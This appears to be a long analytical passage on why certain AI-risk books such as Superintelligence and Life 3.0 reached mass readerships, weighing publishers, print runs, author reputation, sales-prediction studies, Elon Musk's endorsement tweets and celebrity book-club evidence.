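A large trade publisher usually pays the author an advance before the book is finished. The advance counts against future royalties, but the author normally keeps it even if the book sells poorly. A large advance gives the author time to write and gives the publisher a reason to spend more on selling the book. Months before publication, sales representatives present the book to chains, wholesalers and independent stores, whose orders help the publisher decide the size of the first printing. The publisher can also pay retailers for space on their front tables. Its publicists send out advance copies and arrange interviews, and its rights department sells translation rights.

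Knopf did a good deal to publicize *Life 3.0*. Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center* lists an author tour of Boston, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco and Seattle, and names a publicist for journalists to call. It also quotes advance reviews from *Kirkus*, *Publishers Weekly* and *Booklist*, which booksellers and librarians read when deciding what to order. Penguin's New Zealand site dates its e-book to August 29, 2017, the day the Knopf hardcover came out, so readers in New Zealand and the United States could respond to the same burst of publicity.

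University presses tend to pay small advances and print short runs, mainly for libraries and scholars. Oxford University Press, which is much bigger than most, reported sales of £767 million and a trading surplus of £111 million for 2014/15. It was also expanding direct sales to consumers, and thought it was well ahead of other university presses in this. Much of its income came from schoolbooks, journals and English courses, so the total is a poor guide to its budget for a philosophy book. But the press did give *Superintelligence* some of the usual trade treatment. Its American branch put the book on NetGalley, which provides digital copies to reviewers, librarians and booksellers.

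Technical publishers such as CRC Press and Packt are good at reaching engineers and specialist libraries but have little presence on the general-interest shelves of bookstores. A nonprofit can sell a book cheaply, or give it away, and promote it to its own supporters. A self-publisher pays all the costs and depends mostly on online retailers, because few stores will stock a book they can't return.

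### Large publishers had every kind of result

The table sorts the thirteen books by kind of publisher and by the readership classes used earlier.

| Kind of publisher | Wide | Moderate | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprint of a large trade group | *Life 3.0* | *Our Final Invention*, *Human Compatible*, *The Precipice* (US edition) | *Possible Minds*, *The AI Does Not Hate You* |
| Independent trade house | — | *The Alignment Problem* | — |
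| University press | *Superintelligence* | — | *The Technological Singularity* |
| Technical publisher | — | — | *Artificial Superintelligence*, *Architects of Intelligence* |
| Nonprofit or self-publisher | — | — | *Smarter Than Us*, *Surviving AI* |

Penguin Random House published Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (Knopf), Russell's *Human Compatible* (Viking) and *Possible Minds* (Penguin Press). *Possible Minds* did not find a mass readership, even though it included essays by both Tegmark and Russell. The parent company's size therefore did not determine whether a book reached a mass readership.

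The publisher's size also can't explain why *Superintelligence* reached more readers than *Our Final Invention*. Thomas Dunne Books, which published Barrat's book, was an imprint of St. Martin's Press and so part of Macmillan, one of the largest trade publishers in the United States. The book also got publicity from the essay on the *New Yorker*'s website, a favorable review on *Scientific American*'s guest blog in its second week, and a *Washington Post* column that December.

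The kind of publisher seems to matter more at lower levels of readership. Five of the seven books from trade houses reached at least a moderate readership, compared with one of the other six. But part of that gap is circular, because most books in the moderate group were classed as moderate for their press attention, which trade houses employ publicists to get.

### Did a book need bookstores?

None of the four books with little or no general bookstore distribution reached a wide readership. These were *Smarter Than Us*, *Surviving AI* and the two books from technical publishers. This fits the idea that a book needed general bookstore distribution to be widely read, but it is weak evidence. If the two widely read books had been picked at random from the thirteen, both would have come from the other nine 46 percent of the time (36 of 78 possible pairs). Sales data for the four books with little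 or no distribution are also poor.

The BuzzFeed cookbook sold 100,000 copies without making a bestseller list, which suggests that a large enough online following can replace a conventional publisher. None of the four authors had anything like BuzzFeed's audience. For authors without one, getting into stores was probably almost necessary to reach a mass readership, but it was far from enough.

*Smarter Than Us* and *Superintelligence* are a closer comparison. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute, both books came out in 2014, and the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported both. MIRI published Armstrong's book in February and organized an online discussion of Bostrom's in September. The announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*, called the book "eagerly awaited". Participants would read about half a chapter a week, a pace that keeps a long book under discussion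 for months. Both authors therefore had access to a committed network, but only Bostrom, whose publisher was Oxford University Press, reached a large public. Bostrom was also more senior, and his book was much longer and more thorough, which may explain the difference just as well.

### First printings and running out of stock

No announced first printing has turned up for *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* or Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Publishers Weekly printed a long list of notable titles for October 2013, most with their announced first printings. Six came from Barrat's publisher, Thomas Dunne, with printings from 50,000 copies for a history of the Enlightenment to 150,000 for a Wilbur Smith novel. The list does not include *Our Final Invention*, which came out on the first of that month. The smallest printing listed is 50,000, so Thomas Dunne probably planned fewer copies than that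 and did not treat the book as a lead title. Books about technology could get large printings. *Dogfight*, about the rivalry between Apple and Google, had an announced printing of 100,000 from another imprint of the Macmillan group. Publishers announce these figures to impress booksellers and sometimes print fewer copies.

The evidence for *Life 3.0* is only indirect. The catalog of HafenCity University Hamburg records a copy marked "Fifth printing, October 2017", so Knopf had reprinted the book four times by the end of its ninth week, though some of those reprints may have come before publication, in response to store orders. The size of the printings is unknown, so the total could be 15,000 copies (five runs of 3,000) or 100,000 (five runs of 20,000). Either way, Knopf could replace stock while people were still asking for the book.

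Oxford apparently printed too few copies of *Superintelligence* to meet early demand. The commenter from MacAskill's campaign who explained the bulk orders for *What We Owe the Future* also recalled that *Superintelligence* had sold out or run low early on, which delayed shipping on launch day, and added that a reprint can take more than a month. The commenter was recalling this eight years later and didn't give a number of copies or specify whether the launch was the British or the American one. The account is plausible, though, because American demand had two months to build up. On July 16, 2014, a member of the Extropy mailing list, an old transhumanist forum, noted that Amazon already had the book in Britain and was taking American pre-orders for September 3.

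A shortage like this hurts a book's ranking more than its total sales. Suppose 3,500 Americans tried to buy *Superintelligence* in its launch week, but retailers had only 2,000 copies. BookScan would record 2,000 sales, too few for that week's *Publishers Weekly* top 25, although 3,500 would have beaten the book in 11th place. Most of the other 1,500 buyers might wait for the reprint, but their purchases would then be spread over several weeks in October. Albert-László Barabási, a network scientist who studies book sales, said in Northeastern University's *Scientists decode what makes a New York Times bestseller* that virtually all *Times* bestsellers are "built up from week one". He said that a book without that early momentum may sell many copies and still miss the list, as Bostrom's apparently did.

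Knopf's tour was a way to concentrate sales in the first weeks, when they count most for the rankings. It probably sold few books directly. If each of the five stops sold 150 copies, the tour sold 750, perhaps a tenth of the book's estimated American print sales for its two weeks on the list. A tour also gives local newspapers and radio stations a reason to cover the book and local stores a reason to order more copies. Those effects may well have been larger, but nobody outside Knopf can measure them.

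### How well known the authors were beforehand

Publishers use the term "platform" for an author's existing audience, reputation and access to the media. Only the platform an author had before publication can help explain a book's sales, because a successful book also enlarges its author's platform.

Whether an author's fame came before or after the book matters most for Bostrom. His author biography in Simon & Schuster's *Nick Bostrom* mentions more than 1,000 media interviews, repeat appearances on the main TED stage and two listings among *Foreign Policy*'s top 100 global thinkers. It dates none of these, and *Superintelligence* surely brought in many of the interviews. Bostrom gave his most-watched TED talk in March 2015, eight months after the book's British publication. Also after the book came out, he was traveling overseas almost every month to lecture, at places including Google's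 headquarters, according to the *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015). *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that he briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015.

Bostrom's reputation before *Superintelligence* was narrower. In early 2014 he was well known to philosophers, futurists and a devoted online community, but he had no record of selling to the general public. In the late 1990s he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted the use of technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, and he gave interviews to the BBC about it. In 2003 he published an argument that humans may be living in a computer simulation, which spread well beyond philosophy departments. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who also produced a documentary featuring Bostrom. Ough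 writes that the first grant was enough for a few people for three years. Bostrom's three earlier books, which Fitch lists in *Letter from Utopia*, were all academic works. Routledge published *Anthropic Bias* in 2002, and Oxford University Press published the other two, *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008 and *Human Enhancement* a year later. *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a planned book on catastrophic risks.

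Tegmark did have such a record. Knopf had published his *Our Mathematical Universe* in 2014, and Publishers Weekly identified him by that title when it reviewed *Life 3.0*. The biography at MIT Press Bookstore credits him with more than 200 technical papers and appearances in dozens of science documentaries, though a few of the documentaries may have come after *Life 3.0*. As president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, he had also worked with Elon Musk to start a grants program for AI safety research in 2015, two years before the book. Tegmark clearly had an audience and useful contacts before *Life 3.0* went on sale.

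Russell had the strongest scientific credentials of the group. He co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, from which many computer scientists had learned the subject. But students buy a textbook because a course requires it, and that doesn't make them buy the author's next book for pleasure. Russell's *Human Compatible* also had a major imprint, yet it seems to have reached fewer readers than *Life 3.0*, by a physicist who had come to AI fairly late.

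Barrat made television documentaries, and viewers seldom remember who made them. His authority in *Our Final Invention* came largely from the researchers he interviewed. Chivers was a science journalist who had newspaper readers and knew editors, but few newspaper readers go on to buy a reporter's book. Researchers respected Armstrong and Shanahan, but few other people had heard of them.

The contrast between Bostrom and Barrat suggests that academic standing helped, though it explains the rest of the sample poorly. A review editor could easily treat a warning from the head of an Oxford institute as serious scholarship, and Khatchadourian thought Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigor of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life. But Shanahan, Yampolskiy and Russell were also academics, in fields closer to the subject, and their books did less well than Bostrom's.

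Ford's two books suggest that an author's reputation does not guarantee a large readership for the next book. By November 2018, when *Architects of Intelligence* came out, he had won a major business book prize for *Rise of the Robots* and was better known than when that book was published. Yet *Architects of Intelligence* seems to have reached fewer readers. Ford had moved from Basic Books, a trade house, to Packt, and the new book was a set of interviews rather than his own argument. Either change could explain the smaller readership.

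### What predicts sales across thousands of books

Thirteen books are too few to separate a publisher's influence from an author's. Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues (2019), in a paper also called *Success in Books*, studied a much larger sample. They took the 10,000 top-selling books in BookScan for each month from 2008 to 2015 and kept the 170,927 hardcovers. They used the books published up to 2014 to estimate how each imprint, genre and month of publication usually performed, then tried to predict the first-year sales of 9,702 hardcovers from 2015 using only information available before publication.

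That information consisted of the number of visits to the author's Wikipedia page before the book came out, the sales of the author's previous books, the book's genre, topic and month of publication, and the imprint's past sales. The team trained a program to predict which of any two books would sell more. It then compared each new book with hundreds or thousands of earlier ones whose sales were known, and each comparison counted as a vote for where the new book belonged in the ranking.

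The method scored 0.86 at ranking nonfiction, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.85, so most of the predictive power came from the data rather than the algorithm. Imprint was the most useful predictor in every genre the team examined, followed by the author's previous sales and visibility. Imprint mattered slightly more for nonfiction than for fiction. Genre, topic and month of publication added little.

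These results seem to favor the publisher as an explanation, but a strong imprint's record reflects both its higher spending on selling books and its ability to attract and select authors whose books would probably have sold well elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both, but their data can't separate them. Knopf presumably took on *Life 3.0* partly because it knew how Tegmark's previous book had sold. His platform may therefore have brought him the tour and the publicity, so attributing all their effects to Knopf would overstate the publisher's role.

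Predictions for individual titles were also much less reliable than the overall score suggests. For the top-selling fifth of nonfiction, the typical error was 0.43 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.7 if the logarithms are to base 10. In that case, a book forecast to sell 10,000 copies might sell 3,700 or 27,000. Sales within a single imprint varied even more. Random House's best-selling book of 2008–2014 sold a million copies in a year, and its worst-selling book sold fewer than a hundred.

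The method made one of its worst predictions for Helen Macdonald's *H is for Hawk*, a memoir about training a goshawk. The program predicted sales of about 3,000 copies, and the book sold 140,000. Its publisher, Grove Press, was a good imprint but not a top one, and Macdonald had few previous sales and little visibility. The method would probably have underestimated *Superintelligence* for the same reasons. It might have overestimated *Possible Minds*, since Penguin Press was in the top tenth of nonfiction imprints for both median sales and number of titles.

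The Wikipedia measure would also be a good check on how well known the thirteen authors already were. Counting visits to each author's page in the month before publication would put them on one scale and exclude any fame the book brought later.

The earlier study by Yucesoy and colleagues, from 2018, covers only bestsellers, the 2,468 fiction and 2,025 nonfiction hardcovers that appeared on the weekly *Times* lists between August 2008 and March 2016. It can't show what separates a bestseller from a failure, but it shows that a previous bestseller is not necessary. Among the nonfiction authors, 85 percent had only one bestseller in the period. Of the 591 who had started publishing in 2008 or later, 531 made the list with their first book. That second figure overstates the advantage of a first book, because most of these authors had published only one book by then. Authors with several books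 usually sold about as many copies of each book as of the previous one, and the exceptions were mostly books in a different genre. Ford's move from argument to interviews may be a mild example of such a change.

The same team found that sales of most bestsellers peak within ten weeks and then fall away. Among nonfiction bestsellers with at least two years of data, 94 percent of hardcover sales came in the first year. The researchers describe the pattern with a formula in which a book's weekly sales depend on how attractive it is to buyers, how many copies it has already sold, and how much its novelty has worn off. Past sales matter because they bring recommendations, reviews and better places in stores. Over a book's lifetime the formula reduces to

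total sales = 30 × (*e*^λ − 1),

where *e* is about 2.718 and λ, which the researchers call fitness, measures the book's appeal relative to others. A hardcover that sells 8,000 copies has a λ of about 5.6, and one that sells 250,000 has a λ of about 9.0. Fitness is only 60 percent higher in the second case, but sales are 31 times as high. A modest advantage in appeal could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the best-known AI risk books and the rest.

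Fitness is a single number that combines the effects of the author's name, the publisher's marketing, the writing and even the cover. Yucesoy and colleagues estimate it from a book's actual sales, and need about 25 weeks of them for a good forecast, so it describes success better than it explains it. The formula also fails when something outside the book trade suddenly sends buyers to a title, and they give prizes, film adaptations and celebrity mentions as examples.

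## What endorsements by Elon Musk and others did

Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence* is the obvious example of a celebrity mention that sent buyers to an AI risk book. The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015) described Bostrom as perhaps most famous for the book, "particularly since" Musk had referred to it. But the book already had some readers and reviewers when Musk tweeted, and he may only have added to them. The order of events and another tweet he sent the same weekend help to separate the two possibilities.

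### The first weekend of August 2014

When Musk tweeted about AI in early August 2014, *Superintelligence* had been on sale in Britain for about a month, and the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* had reviewed it. The American edition was still four weeks away. Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* and Scripps News' *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes* both place the tweets on Saturday (August 2), although the tweets are dated August 3, probably because of time zones.

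The Verge's story, copied on TechYes, quotes three of Musk's tweets in full. In one, he called Bostrom's book worth reading and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Another said that Barrat's *Our Final Invention* was "also worth reading". In the third, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.

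Journalists built their stories around the comparison with nuclear weapons. The Christian Science Monitor, Business Insider and International Business Times ran almost identical headlines, with Musk's name and the words "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Of eight news stories from those few days, seven mentioned nukes or nuclear weapons in the headline and none named a book there, but all eight gave Bostrom's title in the text. Musk had put the title and the warning in the same tweet, so any journalist who reproduced the tweet also publicized the book. At least three of the eight stories also mentioned Barrat's book. Pasick introduced it only as another book that Musk had endorsed.

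The news reached people who didn't follow Musk or read about technology. Newcomb's ABC News article, *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), named the book on August 4, and the local site East Idaho News ran the same text, including the American publication date of September 1. On August 5, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which had Bostrom on its board, noted in *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) that Tech Times and Business Insider had mentioned both CSER and Bostrom's own institute.

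The tweet came up again whenever Musk said something new about AI. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like "summoning the demon", and Kedmey (2014), writing for *Time*, reminded readers of his earlier comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. A news story on the Oxford Martin School's website reprinted the August tweet, including the book's title. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* named both Bostrom's book and Barrat's. Bostrom therefore got a second round of free publicity in the month after his book's American publication.

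Apart from the reviews, most signs of the book's success came after the tweet. It ranked 17th on the science list for August, when the tweet was in the news. But no July sales figures are public, so nobody can tell whether the book was already selling at that rate in Britain, or how many Americans had ordered it before Musk mentioned it.

### The same endorsement for *Our Final Invention*

Musk recommended both *Superintelligence* and *Our Final Invention*, but *Our Final Invention* did less well, so his recommendation was not enough by itself to make any book about AI risk a success.

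The first of several flaws in this comparison is that the two tweets were very different as publicity. The one about Barrat's book contained no warning, and the phrase "also worth reading" gave journalists no headline. They could hardly quote Musk's full tweet about nuclear weapons without mentioning Bostrom, but they could leave Barrat out of the story entirely.

By August 2014, Barrat's book was also ten months old, and its paperback had not yet come out. Stores usually return unsold hardcovers to the publisher within months, so many of them probably had no copy to sell. Reviewers had finished with the book too, while the *Economist* and the *Telegraph* had yet to publish their reviews of Bostrom's. A reader who looked up *Superintelligence* after seeing the tweet would soon find more coverage.

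According to The Bookseller, Quercus published the first British edition of Barrat's book on July 20, 2023, almost ten years after the American edition. British readers could order an imported copy, but British booksellers and newspapers had little reason to notice the book in 2014.

The tweet may still have helped Barrat. If it raised sales of *Our Final Invention* from 30 copies a week to 300, for example, the book would still have been nowhere near a bestseller list. Publishers evidently thought Musk's name was worth using. Both Open Road Media's *Our Final Invention* and The Bookseller's report on the British edition mention that Musk named it one of five books everyone should read about the future. Neither gives a date for that recommendation, which is stronger than the tweet.

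Barrat's book is good evidence that Musk could not make just any book famous. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the tweet that compared AI to nukes, because Barrat never got a tweet like that.

### *Life 3.0* on publication day

Musk recommended Tegmark's *Life 3.0* on August 29, 2017, the day Knopf published it. International Business Times' *Elon Musk warns AI will be 'best or worst thing for humanity'* shows that he called the book "worth reading" and added a short, quotable line about the stakes, as he had done three years earlier for Bostrom's book. This time he also linked to the book's Amazon page, according to BioSpace's *Elon Musk Thinks AI Will Be Best Or Worst Thing For Humanity*. Americans who saw the tweet could buy the book at once, which they couldn't do with the American edition of Bostrom's book in August 2014.

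The coverage had changed too. Brown, in *Elon Musk Says Humans Need to Read This Book*, treated the recommendation itself as the news. In 2014 the headlines had been about AI, and articles had mentioned the book only as the source of Musk's worry.

Musk had endorsed *Life 3.0* before that day. On August 29 the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organization, released a podcast about the book and quoted Musk's description of it as a compelling guide, along with praise from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Publishers and authors usually collect such quotations, known as blurbs, months before publication by sending the manuscript to people they hope will like it. Tegmark had worked with Musk on research grants since 2015, so he was in a better position to ask than most authors. Musk's blurb was therefore partly a product of Tegmark's platform, and treating the two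 as separate advantages would be double counting.

The effect of the tweet is even harder to isolate than in 2014. *Life 3.0* placed 11th in the sales week from Sunday, August 27, to Saturday, September 2, which included the book's first five days on sale, all on or after the day of Musk's tweet. Knopf's publicity and several major reviews fell in the same week. Apart from pre-orders, there were no earlier sales to compare.

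### Endorsements that came after success

Book advertising usually prints famous endorsements together, without dates. The *Superintelligence* page made by Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute quotes Bill Gates first ("I highly recommend this book") and Musk second. The bookseller World of Books lists Musk first, then Gates, then the statistician Nate Silver, then Russell. A reader could easily conclude that all of them helped launch the book. The table lists the best-known endorsements by date.

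| Date | Endorser and book | What had happened to the book by then |
|---|---|---|
| August 3, 2014 | Musk, *Superintelligence* | A month on sale in Britain, two national reviews |
| August 3, 2014 | Musk, *Our Final Invention* | Ten months on sale in the United States |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman, *Superintelligence* | Monthly science list, more national reviews |
| Probably early 2015 | Gates, *Superintelligence* | Monthly science list, more national reviews |
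| By August 29, 2017 | Musk and Hawking, blurbs for *Life 3.0* | Not yet published |
| August 29, 2017 | Musk, tweet about *Life 3.0* | First day on sale |
| End of 2018 | Barack Obama, *Life 3.0* | Two weeks on the weekly list, 15 months earlier |

Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, praised Bostrom's book on his blog. The institute's page doesn't date Gates's endorsement, so the date is inferred from a May 2015 mention in The Register that warnings about AI from Musk, Hawking and Gates had made headlines earlier that year. Both endorsements came after the tweet and the first burst of publicity, so they can't explain how the book became known. They may still have kept it selling, since a recommendation from the co-founder of Microsoft reaches people who pay no attention to Musk.

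Obama's choice of *Life 3.0* as a favorite of 2018 is more clearly a result of the book's success, because a former president is much more likely to come across a widely reviewed bestseller than one of the obscure titles in the sample. His recommendation probably increased sales, but a count of famous endorsers that included him would partly measure the book's earlier success.

Hawking helped *Superintelligence* less directly than he helped *Life 3.0*, which he endorsed in time for publication. Khatchadourian wrote in 2015 that Hawking had echoed the warning in *Superintelligence*, but this need not mean that he endorsed the book. Hawking had spoken about the dangers of AI before Musk's tweet, as Digital Trends noted in its report on the tweet. He helped make the subject respectable, which would have helped Barrat as much as Bostrom.

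### How to measure an endorsement

The simplest measure is a book's sales in the weeks before and after the endorsement. This is misleading for a new book, whose sales may be rising anyway, and for an old one, whose sales are usually falling. A better estimate also uses similar books that nobody famous endorsed:

effect = (sales after ÷ sales before, endorsed book) ÷ (sales after ÷ sales before, similar books).

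Suppose an endorsed book's sales rise from 200 copies a week to 1,000, while sales of books of the same age and kind fall from 200 to 150. Without the endorsement, the book would probably have sold 150 copies a week too, so the endorsement multiplied its sales by about 6.7 (1,000 ÷ 150).

Nobody has published the figures needed to measure how endorsements affected sales of the AI risk books. For *Superintelligence*, these would be weekly British sales from July 2014 onward and American pre-orders by date. BookScan's American data can't provide a proper baseline because the American edition was not yet out when Musk recommended the book. *Our Final Invention* is easier to study because it had been on sale in the United States for more than 40 weeks when he recommended it. Anyone with a BookScan subscription could compare its sales in July and August 2014 with those of other technology books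 published the previous autumn. If its sales jumped, the main effect of Musk's fame on book sales would be visible separately from the effect of a new release.

The clearest case of a Musk endorsement selling a book involves one unrelated to AI. In 2016 he told a Bloomberg writer that he was reading *Twelve Against the Gods*, William Bolitho's 1929 collection of biographies, and that it was "really quite good". Within hours the Amazon price rose from a little over $6 to $99.99, and the book then sold out, Fortune (2016) reported. Musk almost certainly caused the rush, since little else could explain sudden demand for an out-of-print book that day. The episode shows that some of his admirers buy what he reads, but because only about a dozen copies were in stock, it is impossible to tell whether there were 50 such admirers or 50,000.

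### Oprah Winfrey's book club

The best evidence on celebrities and book sales comes from the book club that the American talk show host Oprah Winfrey started on her program in 1996. *From obscurity to bestseller* (Butler, Cowan and Nilsson, 2005) studied the 45 books for adults that Winfrey chose up to 2002. Lacking sales figures, it used *USA Today*'s weekly list of the 150 bestselling books of all kinds. Only 11 of the 45 had been on that list before Winfrey chose them, and none of those had ranked higher than 25th, according to Brigham Young University's *Oprah's impact on book sales bigger than expected*. Each of Winfrey's first 11 choices reached the top four within a week. Her choices also tended to stay on the list longer than other bestsellers.

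In *Demand Spillovers, Combative Advertising, and Celebrity Endorsements*, Garthwaite (2014) used weekly BookScan figures, which the earlier team lacked, to follow 25 of Winfrey's choices between 2001 and 2011. Publishers couldn't influence which books Winfrey picked or when, so the choices were close to a natural experiment. Garthwaite estimated how each title's sales changed from eight weeks before the announcement to 26 weeks after it, allowing for the season, the year and the title's usual sales. He used books that Winfrey had not yet chosen to estimate what would have happened without her endorsement. Sales were no different from usual in the eight weeks before an announcement, which is a good sign that Winfrey was not simply picking books whose sales were already rising.

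Sales peaked in the week after the announcement at about 6,000 percent above their previous level. Half a year later they were still about 390 percent above that level. Little-known books gained the most in percentage terms. Over the first eight weeks, the announcement raised sales by about 12,000 percent for a book whose earlier sales were near the bottom of the range and by about 570 percent for one near the top.

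The two ends of the range are much closer in copies sold than in percentages. Garthwaite's scale of earlier sales is logarithmic and runs from about 150 copies a week to about 3,300. After Winfrey's announcement, a book at the low end would sell about 18,000 copies a week (150 × 121) and one at the high end about 22,000 (3,300 × 6.7). Winfrey apparently brought a fairly constant number of buyers to whatever she chose. If Musk's followers behaved the same way, the obscurity of *Our Final Invention* would not have held it back, and the different outcomes must be due to the tweets, the availability of the books or what happened next.

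A rival book club on NBC's *Today* show offers a closer comparison to *Superintelligence*. Garthwaite collected 16 of its choices from 2002 to 2004, most of them much newer than Winfrey's. Sales jumped after each announcement but fell back faster than they did for Winfrey's choices. They had also been higher than usual beforehand, probably because the books had just come out. It would be similarly hard to separate Musk's effect on sales of Bostrom's book from the effect of its recent release, since it was a month old and already getting reviews when he mentioned it.

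Garthwaite also found that Winfrey's choices were harder to read than the romances, mysteries and action novels they displaced, requiring about one more year of education. A trusted recommendation can evidently persuade people to buy a demanding book, and *Superintelligence* is one. But Garthwaite found no sign that Winfrey increased total book sales. Her viewers seem mostly to have bought her choices instead of other books. If the same is true of Musk's followers, some who bought Bostrom's book would otherwise have bought another book about technology, possibly Barrat's.

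Musk's tweet can't be expected to have had as large an effect as Winfrey's endorsements. She had nearly 7.5 million viewers in 2008, devoted a whole episode to each book and gave people a club to join, and publishers printed special editions, while Musk wrote three short sentences. Still, her results allow a rough guess at the tweet's effect. An extra 20,000 copies a week for eight weeks is 160,000, or about one copy for every 50 viewers. If a million people saw Musk's tweet or a story about it, and were a tenth as likely to buy the book, they would have bought 2,000 copies in two months, or 250 a week. Both assumptions are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of five. But 250 copies a week might have been about enough for a place near the bottom of a monthly science bestseller list, and 2,000 copies is less than 1 percent of the 250,000 that *Superintelligence* had sold by the end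 of 2020.

### Experiments with tweets

Two field experiments have tested what happens when well-known people post on social media. *Tweeting as a Marketing Tool* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a company that broadcast documentaries in seven Chinese cities and advertised them on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The researchers randomly assigned 98 programs to three groups. The company posted nothing about 14, posted about 42, and posted about the other 42 while also paying someone with a large following to repost the message.

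The company's post raised viewing by 77 percent, and the paid repost raised it by another 33 percent, or 57 percent when the original post said where to watch. This suggests that the Amazon link Musk included in 2017 was an advantage over his 2014 tweet. But watching a program the same day takes much less commitment than buying and reading a long book.

Gong and colleagues hired people who were famous only on Weibo. They avoided mainstream celebrities partly because newspapers and television might report a celebrity's post, which would promote the program a second time and distort the result. Bostrom's book got this second promotion when the press reported Musk's tweet. The experiment therefore leaves out what was probably the most important part of the Musk episode, and its estimate of a repost's effect may be far too low for a tweet that makes the news.

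The other experiment, reported by Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (2023), used celebrities. The researchers recruited 46 prominent people and organizations in Indonesia, with a combined 11 million followers, who let them post messages about vaccination from their accounts in 2015 and 2016. Sometimes the account posted the message directly, and sometimes it passed on a message from an ordinary user.

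The design relied on how Twitter displayed retweets. After several people had retweeted a message, a reader saw only the names of its original author and the last person to retweet it. Followers of a celebrity's followers therefore saw the celebrity's name only if the celebrity had written the message. Messages showing the celebrity's name got 72 percent more likes and retweets from these readers than similar messages without it. The celebrity's direct followers saw the name either way, and they were three times as likely to like or retweet a message the celebrity had written as one the celebrity had retweeted.

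In August 2014, Musk tweeted a warning about AI in his own words rather than passing on an announcement from Oxford University Press. The Christian Science Monitor reported that people retweeted or favorited it thousands of times.

Whether attention leads to action is much less certain. In a telephone survey of followers, Alatas and colleagues also found that seeing about 15 more of the campaign's messages over a month made people 21 percent more likely to know its slogan, but they found no effect on the followers' own decisions about vaccination. The survey was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and respondents did report more vaccinations among people they knew. Buying a book is also an easier decision than vaccinating a child. Even so, a single tweet could plausibly make many people familiar with a title but lead only a few of them to buy it.

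### Did Musk make *Superintelligence* a success?

The case that Musk's endorsement made *Superintelligence* a success starts with how unlikely that success was. It was a difficult book from a university press, yet it made international news before its American edition was out, in stories about Musk. Oxford apparently ran short of copies at launch, which would make sense if demand had risen after it set the first printing. The tweet also gave later endorsers a reason to pick up the book, and journalists repeated its title in October. On this view, the tweet mattered mainly because it led to reviews, interviews and invitations that each brought in more readers, and the few thousand copies it sold directly were unimportant.

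Musk may instead have drawn attention to a book that was already becoming successful. The first British reviews appeared without prompting from him, and editors may well have commissioned the next ones before August 3. People interested in AI risk had been waiting for the book. Musk had a copy a month before American publication, which suggests that it was already circulating among people in the technology business. Khatchadourian thought the book drew a strong response perhaps because AI had recently made striking advances, an explanation that doesn't involve Musk.

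The second account fits the evidence somewhat better. It can explain why Barrat's book did not take off and why Bostrom's had modest American sales in the first week of September, a month after the headlines. If a tweet had created the mass readership by itself, the launch should have been stronger, although a shortage of copies could have hidden some of the demand. But amplification may have greatly increased total sales. Without Musk, *Superintelligence* might have been a well-reviewed Oxford book that sold 20,000 or 30,000 copies, which would have been a success for its publisher and put it in the middle group of this comparison.

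Weekly British sales for July and August 2014 would be the most useful new evidence. If the book was selling steadily before August 3 and sales then rose by half, Musk was one source of publicity among several. If sales went from 50 copies a week to 1,000 and stayed high into the autumn, he deserves most of the credit for the book's early success.

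## Publication dates, AlphaGo and the news about AI

News about AI could have sold books on the subject without help from a celebrity. In the most famous AI story of the period, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to check every line of play, so AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. In the second game it made a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Less than two years before the match, Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that, at the rate Go programs were improving, one might beat the human champion in about a decade.

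The AlphaGo match might have raised demand for AI risk books by making their argument easier to believe. People who had dismissed superintelligence as science fiction had now watched a machine overtake expert Go players years earlier than expected, with moves nobody had taught it.

### The books and the news

| Period | News about AI | AI risk books published |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 to July 2014 | Google buys DeepMind (January); Stephen Hawking and three colleagues warn about AI in the *Independent* (May) | *Our Final Invention*, *Smarter Than Us*, *Superintelligence* (UK) |
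| August 2014 to February 2016 | Musk's tweets (August); Hawking tells the BBC that AI could end the human race (December); the Future of Life Institute's open letter (January 2015) | *Superintelligence* (US), *The Technological Singularity*, *Artificial Superintelligence*, *Surviving AI* |
| March 2016 to February 2020 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (March 2016) | *Life 3.0*, *Architects of Intelligence*, *Possible Minds*, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, *Human Compatible* |
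| March to December 2020 | The Covid-19 pandemic | *The Precipice*, *The Alignment Problem* |

Authors in the sample made some of this news themselves. Russell and Tegmark were two of Hawking's three co-authors in the *Independent*. Tegmark's institute published the open letter, which called for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and Hawking and Musk both signed it. So at least for Tegmark, good timing came partly from his platform, because he helped create the interest that his book later met.

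### Before and after the match

By the time of AlphaGo's match in March 2016, *Superintelligence* had already made a bestseller list and the *New Yorker* had profiled Bostrom, so AlphaGo can't explain how the book became a success.

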